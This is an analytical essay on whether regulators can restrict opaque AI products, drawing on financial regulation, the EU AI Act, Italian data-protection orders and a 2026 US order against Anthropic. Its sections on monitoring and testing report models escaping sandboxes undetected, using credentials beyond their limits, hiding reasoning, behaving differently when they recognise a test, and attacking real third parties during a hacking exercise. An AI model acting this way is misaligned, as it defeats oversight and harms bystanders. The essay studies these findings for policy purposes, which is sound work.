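*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why interpretability research has had little practical effect so far. Researchers often work with small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word, and their findings may not apply to a product that holds long conversations. Most methods also require direct access to a model's parameters, which the leading companies usually keep secret. In one comparison, prompting or retraining a model often steered its behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

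Partial explanations can still help a developer find the cause of a fault or rule out a suspected one. But a regulator deciding whether a product is safe would want to know that something dangerous is absent, and showing this remains a largely unsolved problem. Finding a mechanism for deceiving users would show that it exists, but researchers who found none might have looked in the wrong place or used a tool that could not detect it. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

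It has been easier to follow what many models are doing by reading their chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write out before answering. A person or another AI system can check these steps for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that such checks can catch it misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the institute, reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

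Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to a report by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without showing any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

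### What behavioural tests show

Developers also put models in situations where they could misbehave and count how often they do so. For one such test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Pogorelec. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

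A regulator could reasonably conclude from this that Mythos 5 needed closer supervision than its successor. But the 3.1% rate for Mythos 5.2 is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real tasks, because Anthropic chose scenarios that would tempt the model to misbehave, and most real tasks do not.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 differently. As ifeng describes it, researchers told the model to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked its actions but not its reasoning. The model refused in 64% of all its runs. When it did try to escape from the least protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused as often in that sandbox as it did overall, the share of runs that ended in an undetected escape was

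0.36 × 0.45 = about 16%

The same model can therefore appear to have an escape rate of 3%, 16% or 45%. The 3% reflects its tendency to break the rules, while the 45% reflects its skill at avoiding a particular monitor once it has started. A statute that restricted any model with an escape rate above 10% would have to specify the test. The 45% also applies only to the weakest sandbox, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

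In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to attack people unconnected to the exercise through software they maintained. Forty-three runs are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that the model could behave this way and sometimes did.

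### When the model recognises the test

A good evaluation result has become much weaker evidence that a model is safe. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It would not matter if the model behaved the same whether or not it recognised a test, but test results alone cannot establish that.

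An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it treats a situation as real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = 1.8%

In ordinary use, the same model might suspect a test only 10% of the time. The rate would then be

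0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.1%

The tests would understate the danger by a factor of ten. Running more of them would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Financial regulators did not have this problem with contracts for difference (CFDs), because clients' losses did not depend on whether anyone was studying them.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The company examined transcripts from its own behavioural audit using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of them, the tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company offered little or no estimate of whether this awareness made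 the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Testers also cannot solve the problem by discarding every transcript in which a model mentions a test, because Anthropic said that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and that the model did not always put it into words.

The same uncertainty affected the inquiry into AISI's hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. A regulator with less access than either would have trouble settling the matter.

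Bad results deserve more weight than good ones, even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Tests can therefore support imposing a restriction better than they can support lifting one.

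### A companion chatbot for minors

Suppose a companion chatbot remembers what users aged 13 to 17 tell it and sends them unprompted messages. A regulator worries that the chatbot is replacing sleep and time with friends. All figures in this example are invented.

A survey showing that heavy users are lonelier than other teenagers would not prove that the chatbot made them lonely, since lonely teenagers may be more likely to use it. A trial could separate the two explanations. With parents' consent, the developer would randomly divide 20,000 existing users into four equal groups. For 12 weeks, it would switch off the first feature for one group, the second for another, both for a third and neither for the fourth. Researchers would then count the users in each group who met a published definition of problem use, such as regularly losing sleep over the chatbot. Turning a feature off for existing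 users is easier to justify than giving a suspect feature to children who have never had it.

| Memory | Unprompted messages | Users with problem use |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 12% |
| On | Off | 9.5% |
| Off | On | 11.5% |
| Off | Off | 9% |

Unprompted messages raise problem use by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Memory appears to raise it by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. If 500,000 minors use the chatbot, the messages cause roughly 8,000 to 17,000 cases of problem use.

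Without having to explain how the model worked, the regulator could now show that significant harm was likely, provided the definition of problem use covered something serious. It could also choose a proportionate measure. A ban on unprompted messages to minors would remove most of the harm the features cause, so the trial would not justify a ban on memory, let alone the whole chatbot.

The trial provides better evidence of cause than ESMA had in 2018 because it has a control group, but its evidence is worse in other ways. Teenagers may misreport their sleep, and the result could be misleading if those with the worst problems dropped out. Twelve weeks is also too short to show much about the effect of growing up with such a chatbot. The trial should measure benefits too, since some lonely users might miss the messages.

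### A model whose reasoning nobody can read

Now suppose a company sells an AI agent that does most of its reasoning without writing it down. Customers use it for 100 million tasks a year. The regulator fears that during one of these tasks, the agent will break into an important computer system and cause £10 billion of damage, although this has never happened. These figures are also invented.

The regulator could document the opacity with tests like AISI's maths problems, but to show that a restriction was proportionate it would also need some idea of the likely harm.

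It might try to estimate the danger by testing. Statisticians use a simple rule for events that have not yet happened. If *n* independent trials produce no accident, then with 95% confidence

accident rate < 3 ÷ *n*

After a million tests without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as three in a million tasks, or 300 disasters a year at 100 million tasks a year. To show that less than one disaster should be expected in a hundred years, the regulator would have to show that the rate was below one in 10 billion tasks, which would take about 30 billion tests without a disaster. Even those tests would count only if they resembled real tasks and the agent did not recognise them as tests.

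The true rate might equally be zero. Under an intervention power, the regulator bears the burden of proof, so a ban would fail at this step.

A narrower restriction might succeed, because smaller incidents do leave a record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred during security tests that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no others as serious.

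The four cases in 481 million transcripts show that one kind of harm has already happened, but they don't give an accident rate, because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The cases also suggest inexpensive remedies. A regulator could require developers to check that a testing environment is closed before they run hacking tests in it, or limit an agent's internet access while it has hacking tools.

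| Step | Companion chatbot | Agent with unreadable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a feature and a harm | Passes | Passes, though the harm is speculative |
| Show that significant harm is likely | Passes, on the trial | Fails for a catastrophe; may pass for unauthorised access |
| Show that existing rules are inadequate | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| Show that the measure is proportionate | Passes for a ban on unprompted messages to minors; fails for a ban on the chatbot | Fails for a ban on the agent; may pass for limits on its access |
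| State what would end the restriction | A successful trial of a new version | No agreed test |

### Evidence for lifting a restriction

The regulator could promise in advance to lift the restriction on the companion chatbot's feature if a new trial showed that problem use rose by less than one percentage point, even at the upper end of the margin of error. The developer would then know what result it needed to get the feature back. It might limit the messages to one a day, send none at night, and run the trial again.

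A ban on opacity alone offers no such target. Nobody has defined how much of a model a developer would have to explain, and two of the leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. Models are also becoming harder to interpret, so each new one might be further from meeting the condition than the last. Belgium's moratorium on complex products was described as temporary but is still in force after 15 years, even though banks could meet its criteria.

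A regulator could avoid this by asking for evidence that the product is under control, much as the FCA reopened the market in crypto notes even though no one had found a way to value Bitcoin. It might require a monitor to catch a stated share of planted violations, including when the model does not write down its reasoning. It could then allow the product to a limited group of customers and extend access if they reported no serious incidents. A developer could meet both conditions, though neither would prove that the model was safe.

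A regulator could also compare a model with its predecessors. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A regulator who agreed could restrict a model that was markedly less readable than the one before it, and lift the restriction once the developer had restored the lost readability. This would need regular measurements, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers routinely publish a small set of indicators of how well others can follow their models' reasoning. But a readable chain of thought may still leave out what matters, as AISI's tests of models told to omit things suggest.

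Any fixed pass mark would also tempt developers to train for the test. Test designers often keep their questions secret to prevent this. In a simulated market, Dave and colleagues found that secrecy brought scores closer to users' real satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. A regulator would do better to use several tests and change them from time to time.

Regulators do not yet have an official standard to borrow. UK AISI acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it is working with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. A regulator that restricted an unreadable model today would have to write its own conditions for release,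 and should give the restriction an expiry date in case those conditions proved impossible to meet.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Much of the evidence a regulator would need exists only inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

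Apollo wants such evaluators to test specific claims about safety. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists several, including that a developer's monitors cover all its internal uses of AI, that they would detect an agent acting against the developer's wishes, and that the monitors deserve trust. An evaluator could check the first claim against the developer's own list of systems and test the second by planting violations. The results would be much more useful to a regulator than a general assurance that risk was low.

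Outsiders can also improve a company's own searches. Anthropic's first scan for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while assembling material to share with METR, which led it to the fourth incident.

These arrangements are a limited basis for regulation because they rest on agreements with the companies and give a regulator no right to see what the evaluators find. A delay in publication could also take up much of a restriction lasting only three or six months. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may face a conflict of interest if the company they examine is paying them. A statute could address some of these problems by letting evaluators report directly to the regulator and making their access a condition of lifting a restriction.

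On-site access to a model would let evaluators use interpretability methods that require its parameters, but they still could not prove that a dangerous mechanism was absent. The regulator would also still need a trial to measure how a companion chatbot affects teenagers' sleep, because access would reveal little about it.

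## Do regulators already have this power over AI?

Regulators have parts of this power, mostly in the EU. They can remove an AI system that breaks the rules, and two provisions of the EU's AI Act may let them act against a product even if its developer has broken no rules. One covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and regulators probably cannot use it until December 2027. The other lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw the model. In the United States, the government forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026 without publishing its reasons. Each of these powers targets one company at a time, whereas ESMA limited leverage for every broker at once in 2018.

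### The EU's banned practices

Article 5 of the AI Act does apply to the whole market. It bans practices including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

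An authority enforcing the list doesn't have to weigh a ban's benefits against its drawbacks, because legislators have already done so, but it must show that a system fits the description. Opacity is not on the list. To ban a manipulative chatbot, the authority would have to show that it is likely to cause harm, much as a financial regulator would.

Only legislators can change the AI Act's list of banned practices. The European Commission must assess once a year whether the list needs amending and report to the European Parliament and the Council, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. By contrast, the Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses by itself.

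Legislators first extended the list with the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed on 8 July. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December, almost five months later. That is quick for a statute, but slow compared with the temporary rules the FCA can make without consultation.

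The new bans are conditional. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, unless the company has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals mention filters, training the model to refuse, and monitoring for abuse, and say that safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

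This pattern is useful for opaque products. The developer of an image generator does not have to explain how its model produces a picture, but it can't excuse a foreseeable result by saying it didn't intend it. It can keep selling the product by showing that its safeguards work, which outsiders can test. The bans also don't restrict the rest of the product, so they resemble a feature-level restriction more than a ban on image generators.

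### Emotion recognition

One of the original bans forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It rests partly on doubts about whether the technology works. In a recital to the original Act, legislators cited serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems and described them as unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise from one setting to another. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may do so differently from day to day.

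An invented example shows why unreliability matters. Suppose an employer scans 1,000 workers for signs of severe stress, and 50 of them are severely stressed. The system correctly flags 80% of those 50, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 950:

0.8 × 50 = 40 correct flags

0.2 × 950 = 190 false flags

About 83% of the workers it flags are not severely stressed, so a manager who moved everyone it flagged to less demanding jobs would mostly be moving the wrong people.

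Doubts about the science can't fully explain the ban, though. Shops may still use emotion recognition on their customers, which the Act treats as high-risk but doesn't ban. The exception for medical and safety uses would also make little sense if unreliability were the only problem, since mistakes there could do especially serious harm. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't easily refuse a scan that their employer wants, and a bad result could affect their pay or career.

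The precedent therefore supports banning a product that nobody can show to work, when people have little choice about being subject to it. It gives less support for banning a product that works for reasons nobody understands. Anyone can test an emotion scanner against independent evidence of how people feel, even without knowing how the scanner works. A language model may pass many tests of its intended function even though its developer doesn't understand how it works.

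The ban also still applies if a product improves. A company that proved its emotion scanner accurate in a large trial would have to persuade legislators to change the Act, whereas the FCA can revoke a temporary rule when new evidence shows that harm is unlikely.

This ban mostly doesn't cover chatbots, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A workplace assistant that guessed an employee's mood from tone of voice could be covered. One that guessed it from typed messages probably would not be, although the employee might find it just as intrusive.

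### When a system is risky but legal

For everything not on the list, the Act has authorities assess individual systems. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from its national market. It must then tell the European Commission and other member states about the alleged breach, the risk, the measures and their duration, and the company's arguments.

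If neither the Commission nor another authority objects to a national ban within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If one of them objects, the Commission decides within six months of the original notification whether the ban is justified, and can require the country to withdraw it. For practices banned by Article 5, the periods are 30 and 60 days. ESMA has less authority over national regulators, who can disregard its opinion if they publish their reasons.

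But authorities can use Article 79 only when a system breaches the Act. A companion chatbot that told users it was an AI and avoided the banned practices might have no other duties under the Act that an authority could enforce this way. The EU's general product safety law may fill some of the gap, but it's unclear how far it covers software that causes a teenager to lose sleep or friends.

Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the measure is justified. Article 82 is the closest provision in the Act to a product intervention power, because a company can face restrictions even if it has complied with the law.

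Article 82 still only loosely resembles a product intervention power. The authority deals with one system at a time, so a competitor could keep selling another with the same dangerous feature until the authority had evaluated that one too. The authority must also find a risk, which the Act defines as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It would struggle to do this if nobody understood the system well enough to estimate either. Article 82 also doesn't cover a companion chatbot unless the chatbot counts as high-risk.

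The 2026 amendments have probably made Article 82 unusable for now. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 82 has formally applied since August 2026, but the amendments also postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those provisions apply, an authority may have no high-risk systems to use Article 82 on.

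The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not set up their authorities in time, which made compliance more expensive than expected. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterward without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with a risky but profitable system therefore has a reason to sell the first unit early and put off any redesign.

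### The Commission's power over models

Article 93 applies to general-purpose models, regardless of what products other companies build with them. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to Holistic AI's *Article 93*, legislators have not changed the text since adopting it.

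A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores an Article 93 request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers' duties began in August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including Article 93 and the fines, began on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can build a case in stages. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a suspected danger, and it can demand documents from the provider. It can also evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It may then discuss the findings with the provider, and if the provider promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

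The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk to the EU from the most capable models. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Read literally, the Commission oddly needs less evidence to request a recall than to request a new safeguard.

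A court would probably question that reading. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately whatever the article omits, and a provider facing a recall would argue that the harshest request needs at least as much evidence as a milder one. Still, the words "necessary and appropriate" are closer to the low British threshold of "necessary or expedient" than to ESMA's detailed conditions. The short-selling judgment might not be much of an obstacle either, since it concerned how much discretion legislators could give an agency, and the AI Office, which does this work, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency.

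Opacity could support a request indirectly. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider that understood its model too poorly to assess these risks might breach that duty, which would give the Commission a reason to open an evaluation. The Commission would then have to decide whether the provider's tests were good enough, rather than whether the model was "too opaque". Because current tests have weaknesses, either conclusion would be hard to defend.

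The Commission's power over AI models lacks most of the safeguards that apply to financial product intervention powers. Article 93 sets no expiry or review date for a restriction and doesn't require the Commission to publish its request. Providers do have procedural rights, including a chance to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

The 2026 amendments handled products better. They made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would normally include a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and demand explanations of how a system works. Before finding a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It must also publish its final decision, including the main content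 and any penalty.

Companies that ignore its orders can face daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion of annual turnover, that comes to

€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 = about €1.4 million a day

National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a product, and the office must tell them within four months whether it will act. These powers mostly enforce existing duties, so a new office with strong tools may have no rule to apply to a legal feature that harms users. The Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the office has enough power.

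### Italy's data protection orders

A regulator can sometimes stop an AI product with a law written for another purpose. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can temporarily or permanently stop a company from processing personal data. Few chatbots can operate without processing such data. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used this power against three chatbots.

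Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against the companion chatbot Replika on 2 February 2023. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and Replika had no effective way to check users' ages. The Garante suspended the order that June, subject to conditions, and fined the developer €5 million in 2025.

The Garante issued its emergency order on ChatGPT ten days after a data breach on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. In the order, the regulator also questioned the legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access about four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding an age check and giving people more information and more control over their data.

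In January 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with immediate effect. The companies behind it had told the Garante, in reply to its questions, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

These orders worked much like temporary product interventions. The Garante acted within days and told OpenAI what would end the restriction. Unlike a regulator using product intervention powers, however, the Garante had to suspect a breach of data protection law. The Replika order was partly about emotional harm, but a companion chatbot that handled personal data lawfully could cause the same harm, and the Garante would have no grounds to act.

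The Garante's authority also proved fragile. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante ended its investigation of ChatGPT with a €15 million fine, decided in November 2024 and announced that December. It had found that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for training on users' data and had told users too little about it. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

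ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the court ruled entirely on jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads the case. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the breach occurred, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante reached its decision.

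The ruling annulled the 2024 decision, not the 2023 emergency order, which had ended long before. It is therefore weak evidence on whether an authority may act quickly to protect people in its own country, but other final decisions could be annulled in the same way. Financial restrictions avoid much of this problem because a broker selling abroad must follow the rules of the client's country. An AI law could adopt the same rule, or at least keep a case with the authority that opened it.

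### The withdrawal of June 2026

The American case is the most dramatic use of government power over an AI product so far, and the one with the fewest safeguards. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to switch the models off for everyone.

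The government published neither the order nor its reasons. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) adds that Anthropic received no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety controls. It considered the weaknesses minor and also present in other companies' models.

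The legal basis was unclear too. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. Under that Act, officials can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. They have often sent such letters about shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

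The restriction ended almost as suddenly. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models had been unavailable for about 19 days, much less time than a typical financial restriction lasts. But no rule guaranteed that the order would be this short, and nobody outside the government could know on 12 June whether it would last a week or a year.

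A financial regulator would have found it hard to act this way. ESMA would have had to consider whether a narrower measure could deal with the problem, and whether the damage to users was out of proportion to the benefit. An order about foreigners that cut off every American customer would have been difficult to defend on that test. If other models had the same weakness, ESMA could have written one rule for all of them. The measure would also have expired unless ESMA decided to renew it.

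The government had some reason for secrecy, because publishing the details of a jailbreak could help people use it. But it could have named the type of danger, the legal authority and the conditions for lifting the order without giving attackers instructions. Without that information, some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* took this view and called the June order "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Published reasons would have let outsiders judge whether the suspicion was fair.

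Officially, American companies do not need permission to release a model. An executive order earlier in June had called for a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable models, and expressly stated that it did not create a mandatory licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a supporting statute, and that the order cited none.

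In practice, companies have reason to cooperate. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

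This is approval before release, but companies don't know in advance what they have to prove, so it lacks the main advantage of an approval system. Companies can't prepare for the test, and the public can't tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because its developer has good relations with the government.

### How the safeguards compare

The table sets ESMA's power beside the ones that authorities have used, or could use, against AI.

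| Power | Trigger | What the authority must establish | Duration | Published reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA, financial products | Significant investor protection concern, or a threat to markets or stability | That existing rules are inadequate and the measure is proportionate | Temporary but renewable | Given in its 2018 decisions | At least every six months |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A practice on the statutory list | That the system fits the description | Until legislators amend the list | In the recitals | Yearly assessment by the Commission |
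| AI Act, Article 79 | Suspected risk | A breach of the Act | No fixed limit | Details go to the Commission and member states | By the Commission, if anyone objects |
| AI Act, Article 82 | Risk from a high-risk system that complies | The risk | No fixed limit | Details go to the Commission and member states | By the Commission in every case |
| AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | For mitigation, a serious and substantiated concern; for withdrawal, unclear | No fixed limit | No duty in the article | No fixed date |
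| Italy, ChatGPT order (2023) | Suspected breach of data protection law | Grounds for urgent action | About four weeks | Yes | By the Garante, once OpenAI made changes |
| US order to Anthropic (2026) | Undisclosed security concern | Unknown | About 19 days | None | None announced |

No authority in the AI rows has to review its decision at regular intervals and justify it again. Periodic review is the easiest of the financial safeguards to copy, and it may matter more for AI, because a model that warrants restriction may have a much safer successor within six months.

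### Anthropic's draft bill

After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress leaked in October and showed what such a process might look like.

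Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only after persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. TechSpot reported that the threshold for catastrophe was more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording on this was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

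A court hearing would have supplied much of what was missing in June, because a judge would have seen the government's evidence and Anthropic's answer before customers lost access. In exchange for this protection, the draft set a very high threshold, as some of the financial cases show.

The FCA expected its ban on crypto-derivatives to prevent at most £101 million of harm a year, far below $1 billion. German clients' losses on turbos exceeded that sum, but they built up gradually across a very large number of trades, so it would be hard to call any one loss catastrophic or to name a moment when catastrophe was imminent. A regulator can have a significant concern about both products, but it could not have restricted either under a test like the draft's.

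The same would be true of most harm from chatbots. A feature that disrupted the sleep of 10,000 teenagers would be a serious problem, but a court might not count any of them as seriously injured. For the largest risks, the difficulty is the word "imminent", because the government will rarely be able to show that a disaster is close if the developer cannot work out what its model might do. The model's opacity would then usually prevent the government from using the power to control it.

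Anthropic may have aimed the draft only at extreme dangers and expected other laws to cover the rest. A high threshold is more reasonable for that purpose, and for a measure as severe as blocking a whole model. But the government could hold a hearing before blocking a model without having to prove that the danger is imminent. Congress could let a court approve a short suspension on reasonable evidence of a grave danger, then require stronger evidence to extend it. Amodei's November proposal was closer to this approach because it would let the government block a model for an unacceptable risk to the public.

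### Chatbots and children

Legislators have been most willing to restrict particular features where children use them. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required a similar procedure and regular reminders, for users of all ages, since November 2025.

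These laws apply to every operator, so no company loses customers by being the only one to comply. But the restrictions are fixed by statute. If a trial showed that unprompted messages at night were causing teenagers to lose sleep, a reminder after three hours of conversation would not help, and Californian officials could not add a limit on messages themselves.

Britain's Online Safety Act had a different gap. Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covered chatbots that let users share content with one another or that searched several websites. A chatbot that only talked privately with one person could fall outside those categories, although private conversation is the main purpose of a companion chatbot. China's internet regulator went further in December 2025, when it published draft rules for humanlike AI services. These included a special mode for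 minors, a guardian's consent before a minor could use emotional companionship, and reminders after two hours of continuous use.

Australia's system comes closest to a product intervention power. Industry groups draft codes of practice, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, registers them if they protect people adequately. If a code doesn't, eSafety can write a binding standard itself. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require companies to prevent AI companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging them to harm themselves, with age checks where necessary.

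eSafety can therefore set rules for a whole industry without first proving that any company broke the law. Its codes mainly concern harmful content, which a regulator can recognise by reading it. A memory feature that made a teenager dependent on a chatbot might never produce a single objectionable message, so a code about content would miss it.

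## Can a restriction on an AI feature be enforced?

A regulator could enforce a rule about a chatbot's memory or unprompted messages fairly well, because companies build those features into services they run themselves. It would have much more trouble restricting an ability of the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computers, because other companies' models may acquire the same ability within months, and some of those companies publish their models for anyone to copy.

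### Defining the product

ESMA could define a CFD by its contract terms, whatever a broker called it. No comparable document lists everything a general-purpose model can do, and its developer may discover some of its abilities only after release.

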